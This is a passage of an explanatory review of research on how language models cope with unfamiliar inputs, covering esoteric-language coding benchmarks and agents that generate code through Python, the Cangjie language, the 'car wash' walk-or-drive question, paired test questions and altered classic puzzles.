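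To find out what went wrong, the researchers had another language model grade the written reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning usually followed the right plan, which was to work out the hidden number, change the input and calculate the new result. But their grades for carrying out the calculations fell sharply on programs with loops or several hidden numbers.

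## Rare programming languages, with and without tools

A rare programming language causes a different problem from a redefined plus sign, because the model has had little practice writing answers in that language. To test this, Sharma and Chopra built EsoLang-Bench, a set of 80 short programming problems that models have to solve in five esoteric languages, most of them invented as puzzles or jokes. Python has between 340 and over 60,000 times as many GitHub repositories as each of these languages, by the count described earlier.

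The five languages are Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare. Befunge-98 lays its commands out on a grid, and a program can run through them in four directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, and Shakespeare programs look like the scripts of plays.

### One small program in two languages

This Python program reads two digits, such as 34, and prints their sum:

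```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

This Brainfuck program does the same, as long as the sum is below 10:

```text
,>,<[->+<]>>++++++[-<-------->]<.
```

Brainfuck's memory is a tape of cells, each of which starts at 0 and can hold a number up to 255. The angle brackets move one cell right or left, and the plus and minus signs add or subtract 1 in the current cell. A comma reads a character into the current cell, and a full stop prints the character stored there. Commands in square brackets repeat until the current cell is 0.

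Computers store characters as numbers, and the codes for "3" and "4" are 51 and 52. The program reads these into the first two cells. The loop `[->+<]` then takes 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second until the first reaches 0, which leaves 103 in the second. The code for "7" is 55, so the program still has to subtract 48. It puts 6 in a third cell as a counter, subtracts 8 from the second cell six times, and prints the result.

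The benchmark's own addition problem is harder because its tests include numbers such as −50 and 999, so a solution has to handle minus signs and numbers too large for one cell.

### Results without tools

Sharma and Chopra tested five models. Each prompt contained documentation for the language and a description of the problem. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The table shows the percentage that GPT-5.4 solved in the rare languages. The last column shows the results when the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing its output and the expected output for every test.

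| Language | Public repositories | Documentation only | Three worked examples | Rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

No other model beat GPT-5.4's best score in any of these languages. The models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the set.

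Sharma and Chopra report that three worked examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. That figure matches the average rise in each language's best score. The average rise across all models and languages was only about a quarter of a point.

An appendix lists the worked examples as three of the benchmark's own 80 problems, although according to the main text they don't reveal any solutions. If the appendix is right, a model could have scored 3.75% by copying from its prompt. No model scored even that much in Whitespace, so the zeros there probably reflect trouble producing the text as well as trouble programming.

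The type of error differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15% to 20% of GPT-5.4's attempts were invalid code, and faulty logic was more common. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of attempts failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra conclude that models can't produce valid code at all in the rarest languages, and get the logic wrong in the somewhat more common ones.

This trend is weaker than it looks. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, yet its errors resemble Brainfuck's. The languages also differ in how easy it is to write invalid code. Brainfuck ignores any symbol that isn't a command, so almost any text with matching brackets will run, whereas a Shakespeare program has to follow rules about which characters are on stage.

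### The same problems with tools

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to coding agents (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). They left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session and kept its files between problems. It could run programs on its own test inputs any number of times, but it had only three submissions per problem. Each submission returned only the number of hidden tests passed, out of six.

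| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

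The researchers ran every combination three times, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two. Both studies tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 went from at most 11% to nearly 100%, so its earlier scores didn't show the limit of what it could do in these languages. Kimi gained much less from the same tools, and most of its gain was in Whitespace.

These agents' scores are much closer together on ordinary software work. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from Python projects, all six score between 73% and 80%.

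### How an agent writes Brainfuck through Python

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly avoided writing the rare language themselves. They wrote a program in Python that printed a program in the rare language, a technique called metaprogramming. Here is a minimal generator for the addition program above:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.pos = "", 0

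    def at(self, cell, text):
        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step + "<" * -step + text
        self.pos = cell

    def move(self, src, dst):
        self.at(src, "[-")
        self.at(dst, "+")
        self.at(src, "]")

FIRST, SECOND = 0, 1
bf = BF()
bf.at(FIRST, ",")
bf.at(SECOND, ",")
bf.move(FIRST, SECOND)
bf.at(SECOND, "-" * 48 + ".")
print(bf.code)
```

The function `at` goes to a cell and adds commands there. Python tracks the current position, so `at` can work out how many angle brackets to write. The function `move` writes the loop that adds one cell to another. The last lines can then refer to cells by name, and Python prints the finished Brainfuck.

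Opus 4.6 started using this method partway through its Brainfuck session. It wrote the first three programs by hand, each at most 115 characters long. Its hand-written solution to the addition problem was 1,884 characters long and failed. It then wrote a Python library that stored each decimal digit in its own cell and the sign in another, and that could copy numbers and write conditions. The library produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests.

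When a generated program failed a test, the agent corrected the Python and regenerated the program. It also reused the library, so later problems needed less new code. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus planned a program to find the least common multiple of two numbers by combining parts it had already written for multiplication and the greatest common divisor.

Using a Python generator would help even if length were the only difficulty. A model that miswrote one character in 10,000 would have about a 9% chance of writing 24,500 characters without a mistake. The generator is much shorter and in a language the model handles well, and running it produces the repetitive code exactly.

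### Removing the generators and sharing them

Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by forbidding them. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved when it had to write its generator in a particular language, and when it could not use a generator.

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Rust | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
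| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

The drop was large, and the generator's language made little difference except for Opus with Rust. However, the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line. Agents use the command line for much more than running generators, so some of the drop may come from losing its other uses.

Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 at best in the earlier study. Other parts of the agent set-up must have helped too. In the earlier study, the model treated each problem separately and had to reply with the program itself, whereas an agent can save code that works and reuse it on the next problem. Feedback in the earlier study gave more information about the tests, because it included every expected output, but the model was allowed only five revisions.

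The researchers then tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker agents. One version of the prompt added detailed written advice, drawn from Opus's session, on how to build a generator, store numbers as digits and test the result. Another added the same advice and a small library of general-purpose code that contained no solutions to the problems. The table again shows problems solved out of 80.

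| Language | Agent | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Brainfuck | GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Brainfuck | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98 | GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Befunge-98 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle-ranking agents lacked working code more than they lacked the idea. The Brainfuck results support this well. The Befunge-98 results are harder to explain, because that library's only tool was a simulator and the agents could already run Befunge-98 programs. The simulator may have made it easier to run many tests at once, or the agents may have used its code as a precise description of the language.

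Allowing more test runs didn't help every agent either. When the researchers raised the limit from 3 per problem to 30 and then removed it, Opus improved in both languages and Sonnet improved in Befunge-98, but Haiku stayed near the bottom in both.

### Why Whitespace went from 0% to 100%

No model solved any Whitespace problems in the first study, but three agents solved all 80 in the second. Of those three, only GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies.

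The main difficulty with Whitespace is writing it down. To store the number 5, a program needs two spaces for the command, a third for the plus sign, then tab, space, tab for binary 101, and a line break. In the first study, models had to produce such sequences directly in their replies. They often added an English introduction or code formatting marks, even when the researchers told them to use only spaces, tabs and line breaks. These additions broke the programs because Sharma and Chopra's interpreter rejected visible characters. Even an interpreter that ignored visible characters would treat the spaces between English words as commands.

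Whitespace programs are written in invisible characters, which an agent can have Python write to a file. Before its first Whitespace problem, Opus wrote an 84-line program that translated readable commands such as "push", "add" and "store" into the right sequences. With that translator, Whitespace was a fairly ordinary language to work in. It has built-in commands for multiplying, dividing, and reading and printing whole numbers, which a Brainfuck programmer has to build from single steps. This probably explains why even the weakest agents did best in Whitespace.

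In their summary on the project's web page, Sharma and colleagues say that agents solved Whitespace without building a generator. The paper's detailed record of Opus's session contradicts this. That record also fits the results better, since the same models had failed so completely when they replied directly.

### Rarity and difficulty

These languages are both rare and hard by design, and either could explain a low score. Sharma and Chopra respond that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, so difficulty alone shouldn't push scores close to zero. This reply is weak because skill at mathematics doesn't show that a model can keep track of hundreds of memory cells, and mathematical writing is common in training data. Sharma and Chopra also acknowledge that a proper test would need an artificial language whose frequency in training researchers could control.

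The agents' results suggest that a language's difficulty matters a lot. Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages in the second study, but three of the six agents did worst in it, and two more did equally badly in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. If rarity were the main obstacle, the agents should have done best in Brainfuck.

Cangjie offers a better way to separate the two. Huawei released it in 2024 as a practical, general-purpose language for HarmonyOS apps. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated 248 Python exercises into Cangjie. Most came from HumanEval, where leading models typically score 95% or more in Python. The table shows the percentage that GPT-5 solved from a description alone, and when also given a correct Python solution.

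| Help given to GPT-5 | Description only | With Python solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Passages found in the documentation | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| Similar code found in public projects | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| Short guide to the syntax | 50.4 | 37.9 |
| Coding agent with documentation and compiler | 66.9 | 77.0 |

GPT-5 solved almost nothing in Cangjie without help, so a model can fail even in a language that wasn't designed to be hard. Across all six models tested, about 83% of failures without help came from using other languages' syntax. For example, models wrote `if x > 0:` as in Python, although Cangjie requires brackets around the condition. This is the familiar-answer error again, and it occurs because Cangjie looks enough like common languages that models carry over their syntax.

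The Python solutions made this interference worse in some cases. With the syntax guide, GPT-5's score fell by 12.5 points when it was also given a correct Python program, and more of its code failed to compile. The agent could correct such mistakes after the compiler rejected its code, and it benefited from the Python solutions.

The syntax guide, only 2,146 tokens long, raised GPT-5's score by about 46 points. GPT-5.4, a newer model, solved at most 2.5% of EsoLang-Bench problems, even though those prompts also contained documentation. The problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the remaining difficulty in the esoteric languages was in writing programs, not just in knowing the rules.

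### Learning a language from its documentation

A model can learn some of an unfamiliar programming language while using it, without any change to its weights. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built an agent to do this and tested it on their own set of Cangjie problems. The agent could browse and search the official documentation, look up a data type, run short pieces of code and submit a solution to public tests. It had 15 turns per problem, and its final score came from a separate set of private tests.

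| Model | No help | Repeated searches of the documentation | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 65.8 | 81.9 |

These are the percentages of problems solved when the models wrote new code from a description. The agents usually read first, then alternated between reading and running code, and spent the last turns checking. When Shen, Cheng and colleagues removed the tools for running and submitting code, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 73.5% to 53.6%, about the same as its score with repeated searches. Removing the search tool lowered the score equally. Reading and testing evidently depend on each other, because a compiler can reject a wrong guess without showing where to find the right rule.

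Without help, models did much better when repairing an existing Cangjie program, scoring between 56% and 66%. The faulty program already contained valid syntax, so the models had less to learn.

Agents can use a lot of tokens to get these results. On the HumanEval exercises, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 used about 392,000 tokens per problem as an agent and solved 84.8%. Ten separate attempts with the syntax guide used about 46,000 tokens, and at least one attempt was correct for 96.3% of the problems. Making several attempts only works if the user has reliable tests to pick out a correct one.

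Even when models handle an established language well, they can use more tokens in it than in a more common one. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) had five models work as agents on the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Accuracy was mostly similar across languages, but OCaml, the least common of the four in public code, took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens as Python.

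The agents' records show how they used some of those tokens. Qwen3.6 spent 12 turns solving one OCaml problem in Python before translating the answer. Gemma 4, the only model that was much less accurate in OCaml, sometimes resubmitted broken code unchanged. Of its failed versions, 92% didn't compile, so the tests rarely showed whether its method was right. In one case it tried 14 times with no change in the test results, then found the error in its OCaml and passed every test with the same method.

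## Everyday questions with one deciding fact

A question can use only familiar words and still have an unusual right answer. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

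### Why most models said walk

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose walking. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, 5 always chose driving, 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. The five were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 chose driving seven times out of ten, while the newer GPT-5.2 never did.

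People nearly always walk 50 metres, and most writing reflects this, so a model's prior strongly favours walking. The car has to make the trip too, which should override this prior, but that fact isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the purpose of the trip. A builtin swap differs because its prompt contains the deciding fact.

Jo sorted Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers. In about 70% of them, the model considered only distance, and in about 20% it added that walking saves fuel or helps the environment. In the remaining 10%, it mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

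The model had the knowledge it needed. With no other instructions, Sonnet 4.5 got the question wrong in all 20 trials, but it corrected itself in 19 of them when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. That follow-up nearly gives the answer away, so the corrections show only that the model could use the fact once someone pointed it out.

IBM scientist Chris Hay suggests in the company's article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off. Some of Wunderlich's results fit this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, while the version without reasoning was never right. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was always wrong.

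A model can also identify the deciding fact in its chain of thought and then fail to use it in its answer. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks describes a run in which DeepSeek R1 worked out that the answer was to drive, but then began treating the question as a riddle and answered "walk".

Some of the right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than a 50-metre drive. In all ten of Wunderlich's later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

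### Later polls

Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, said that people could no longer reproduce the failure because models had learned the question from Reddit. Later polls suggest that this was true of only some models. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In two other Opper polls, walking won 36 of 49 votes in one and driving won 15 of 29 in the other. The polls used different sets of models, some of them old, so they can't show whether models are improving.

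There are signs, however, that models have learned from the question's publicity. In one Opper poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose to take the car and cited the "AI car wash test" in its explanation. A correct answer to the original question is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a similar one. No one appears to have published results for the leading models released in autumn 2026, and they would now reveal little without new questions of the same kind.

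### How distance and purpose combine

*The Model Says Walk* offers the most careful study of these failures. Its first experiment measured how strongly seven open models preferred one answer to the other as the distance changed. The researchers computed the log-odds

$$s(d) = \log \frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

at 14 distances $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A positive value favours walking. They did this for trips to a car wash, where driving is always right, and for trips to a coffee shop, where the answer should depend on the distance.

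If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, $s$ would be negative for the car wash at every distance. In six of the seven models it was positive at short distances. The car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but was lower:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. In the terms used earlier for the builtin swap, the distance sets the prior and the purpose of the trip supplies the shift.

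| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which the model would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
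| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

For Qwen3 32B at 10 metres, making the purpose of the trip to wash the car cuts the odds in favour of walking from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1. The model responds to the purpose, but not nearly enough to favour driving. The shift is only roughly constant across distances. For Qwen3 8B, it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9.

GPT-OSS 120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. The researchers argue that it chose correctly by luck, because it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its car-wash curve still fell as the distance grew, which they take as a sign that the need for the car did not determine its answer.

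The slope alone is weak evidence for this, since a sensible adviser might also recommend driving more confidently for 100 kilometres than for 10 metres. The model's other results are stronger evidence. GPT-OSS 120B chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs and did badly on similar questions in the larger test described below.

The sweeps measured the answers the models gave without first writing out any reasoning. They therefore show how strong the initial bias towards walking is, and reasoning might overcome it. One of the two extra scenarios is also questionable. It counts driving to a tyre shop on a flat tyre as correct, although the same researchers elsewhere give driving on a flat tyre as an example of something that won't work.

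### Which facts models miss

To see how common these failures are, the researchers wrote 500 prompts and gave each one to 14 models ten times. In 142 of the prompts, an appealing option fails because of a fact the user doesn't mention. The option might appeal because it is nearby, cheap or quick, or because its name sounds right for the job. The table groups these prompts by the missing fact.

| Why the appealing option fails | Example | Average accuracy (%) |
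|---|---|---|
| An object has to be present | Walking to the car wash | 61.5 |
| The method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0 |
| A precondition isn't met | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3 |
| The business doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9 |
| A step or time window is missed | Going to a shop that has closed | 81.7 |

Overall, the models answered 84.2% of these questions correctly. Questions where an object had to be present were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1% on them, GPT-5.4 60.6%, GPT-OSS 120B 31.7% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%.

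One possible reason is that the other facts concern the option itself. Anyone who thinks about carrying a sofa has to think about its weight, but it is easy to compare walking with driving without thinking about where the car will end up. Part of the gap may also come from the lure, because many of the questions about a missing object used a short distance, which was the hardest kind of lure in general.

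Accuracy also depended on the strength of the lure. On 19 questions that came in three versions, it rose from 70.0% with a strong lure to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. In the car-wash example, the car wash is 50 metres from the front door in the strong version and two miles away in the weak one. Some of this improvement doesn't show better reasoning, because a model that failed to account for needing the car at the car wash would still recommend driving two miles.

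### Pairs that differ in one fact

A model may get the car-wash question right because it takes account of the need for the car, or because it favours driving whenever someone asks. *The Model Says Walk* tells these apart with CORE-100, a test of 100 everyday choices, each written in two versions. An unstated fact rules out the easier option in one version, and a small edit removes that fact in the other, so that the easier option becomes the better one. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp.

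Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model chooses the more demanding option when the deciding fact applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it does so when the fact has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Suppose one version asks about going to a car wash to wash the car, and the other about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The researchers asked for seven answers to each version. If a model chooses driving all seven times for the wash and twice for the gift card, $p_A$ is 1, $p_R$ is about 0.29, and $S$ is about 0.71. A model that always recommends driving answers the first version correctly every time, but its selectivity is 0, the same as for a model that always recommends walking.

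The researchers drafted 141 candidate questions with the help of a language model, then had five raters answer both versions of each question. No rater saw both versions of the same question in one round. A question qualified only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the answer to each version, and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The two versions of each qualifying question differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

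The table shows how often each model chose the more demanding option. The last column covers only the 16 questions where an object has to be present.

| Model | Fact applies (%) | Fact removed (%) | Selectivity | Fact applies, object must be present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.876 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 0.843 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.826 | 100 |
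| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.816 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99 | 19 | 0.795 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 23 | 0.714 | 69 |
| Qwen3 32B | 90 | 25 | 0.653 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87 | 24 | 0.637 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.610 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.410 | 28 |
| Human raters | 96.5 | 9.8 | 0.867 | – |

Every model made more mistakes when the deciding fact was absent than when it applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a deciding fact, but on 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the demanding option in both versions. It ranks fourth on selectivity, though it would rank first on trick questions alone.

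The average accuracy on the two versions is $(1 + S)/2$. GPT-5.4's average is 80.5%, compared with 92% on the trick questions alone. Testing only the trick questions overstated the accuracy of all ten models by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The raters' score is probably too high, because the same ratings were used to choose the final questions, and questions that people disagreed on were left out.

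Selectivity also counts two different kinds of mistake equally. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, but someone who drives there for a gift card still gets the gift card. Driving counts as wrong in the second case because most raters preferred walking. A high $p_R$ is therefore good evidence that a model isn't using the deciding fact properly, but weaker evidence of how much harm its advice would do.

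The models applied absent facts at similar rates across all five types of question, from 19% to 28% of the time. But they missed facts mostly in questions where an object had to be present. They chose correctly on those 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for every other type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

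Stating the deciding fact helped the models that tended to miss it. The researchers added a clause with the fact to each question, such as one saying that the couch was too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the couch's fabric. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout and by 12 points more for GPT-OSS 120B. For models that already did well, the difference was at most 7 points.

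Paired tests also need careful grading, because a grader can evidently make the same mistake as the models it is grading. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers, first with notes on the hidden fact each question was designed to test. Both versions of a pair had the same notes. Where the fact had been removed, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 accurately.

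### Noticing the problem and carrying on

The pairs above only require the model to choose between two options. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for a plan or a calculation that makes no sense. A request might involve carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The prompts contain plenty of numbers that invite calculation. A correct response identifies the problem instead of supplying a plan that ignores it.

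Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, with 54.8% correct, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Models would fail less often in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote prompts that a strong model handled correctly and kept the versions that exposed failures.

The failure rate is less informative than the type of failure, which was often to recognise the problem and carry out the task anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the prompts and responded correctly on 27.1%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model in CORE-100, did it on 33.2% and responded correctly on only 14.4% here. Using a fact to choose between two options is apparently easier for a model than using the same kind of fact to decline a calculation the user has requested. Wu and colleagues also found that models often showed the relevant knowledge when asked about it separately from the task.

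### Altered versions of famous puzzles

Models have a strong prior on the car-wash question because short walks are so common, and on an altered version of a famous puzzle because the solution to the original appears many times in the training data.

For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), writers followed instructions to take a puzzle that all language models should know and make the smallest edit that gave it a trivial answer, preferably one different from the original. They then checked that large models still gave the old answer or used the old method, and tried another edit if not. In one example, based on a puzzle about lockers that people repeatedly open and close, Gemini answered 10 to both versions. Because the writers discarded edits that models could handle, the failure rates don't measure how often models would fail after an arbitrary edit.

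*ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) uses a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle in which the host opens no door. The contestant picks door 1 and the host asks whether she would prefer door 2. With no losing door revealed, each door still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize, so switching gains nothing. The same study also changes the puzzle in which a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. His boat now has three secure compartments, so he can take all three across at once instead of making the usual series of crossings.

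*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) applies the paired method to 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is explained by simply counting the days. Testing the original as well helps distinguish a model that can't solve riddles from one that sees a riddle where there isn't one.

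The largest of these tests is by Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, who wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by hand. They changed numbers, conditions or other details so that the original answer no longer fitted. The leading models of the time were almost perfect on the originals. On the variants, people who checked the answers gave these scores:

| Model | Correct answers on variants (%) |
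|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.5 |

Models repeatedly gave the original puzzle's solution, sometimes with a justification that didn't fit the new puzzle, or an elaborate solution to a problem that had become simple. Reasoning training helped a good deal. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while the reverse happened on only 3. Still, o3 missed about two in five variants. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

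Not every variant is easy. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, but the heat makes that implausible. A multiple-choice version includes the option that the dog is bald. This looks more like a new riddle than a simplified one. A model that answers "frozen" may be recalling the original riddle, but many people who have never heard it might give the same answer.

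### Prompts that seem to help

If a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it, a better prompt might fix the failure. Jo tested several additions to the prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser had no effect. Adding facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, raised the share of correct answers from 0% to 30%. Asking the model to describe the situation, task, action and result in order, as job candidates do in the STAR interview format, raised it to 85%.

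The task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there. As with the builtin swap, it probably helps if the model states the deciding fact before it answers.

The improvement did not hold in a realistic setting. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model was right in all 100 trials of a repeat test. When the same format was part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

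Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers under 60 words, and Jo didn't test these features separately. The follow-up didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it can't show how much STAR contributed to the perfect score. Both studies used a single question with no version in which walking was right, so they can't rule out that STAR simply made the model favour driving.

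*The Model Says Walk* tested three prompts on four models. One asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions needed to reach the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. The researchers preregistered the 12 comparisons, meaning that they fixed the analysis before collecting the results. After a correction for the number of tests, only one comparison showed a reliable gain in selectivity. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Half of the 12 estimates were negative.

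Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 choose the demanding option about 5 percentage points more often when the deciding fact was absent, but hardly changed its answers when the fact applied. A fourth prompt, which the researchers analysed separately, asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. This prompt cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test of only trick questions would not have shown this drop, because the model's accuracy on those questions barely changed.

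The three prompts barely helped GPT-5.4 on car-wash questions, the type where an object has to be present. All of the model's wrong answers were on the 16 questions of this type. Each prompt raised its accuracy across all 100 trick questions by 0.4 points, or about 2.5 points on those 16 if its other answers stayed correct.

The test format may explain part of this failure. Models had to put their choice on the first line, so a model that did no private reasoning would have chosen before listing any conditions. Jo suspects the same problem in the interview-coaching prompt.

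In the 500-prompt test, which allowed free-form answers, asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions helped it on both kinds of question. The share it answered correctly in all ten samples rose from 71.8% to 82.4% when the deciding fact applied and from 58.9% to 70.9% when the fact had been removed. Greater caution can't explain both gains. But the same request lowered Llama 4 Scout's score from 66.9% to 57.0% when the fact applied, so letting a model write before it answers is not a reliable remedy either.

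Accuracy on the altered puzzles also rose, by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, when Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. That instruction suits puzzles that state all their conditions, but it could easily lower accuracy on the car-wash question, where the model has to supply the deciding fact itself.

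## How people do on the same inputs

Miceli-Barone and colleagues expected programmers to find the builtin swap easy but did not test any, so any comparison with people has to come from other tasks. "Easy" could mean that people can get the right answer, get it without effort, or notice something odd about the input. A programmer might complete `print_len` correctly after a minute's thought, or notice the strange first line and still write `print(len(x))` out of habit.

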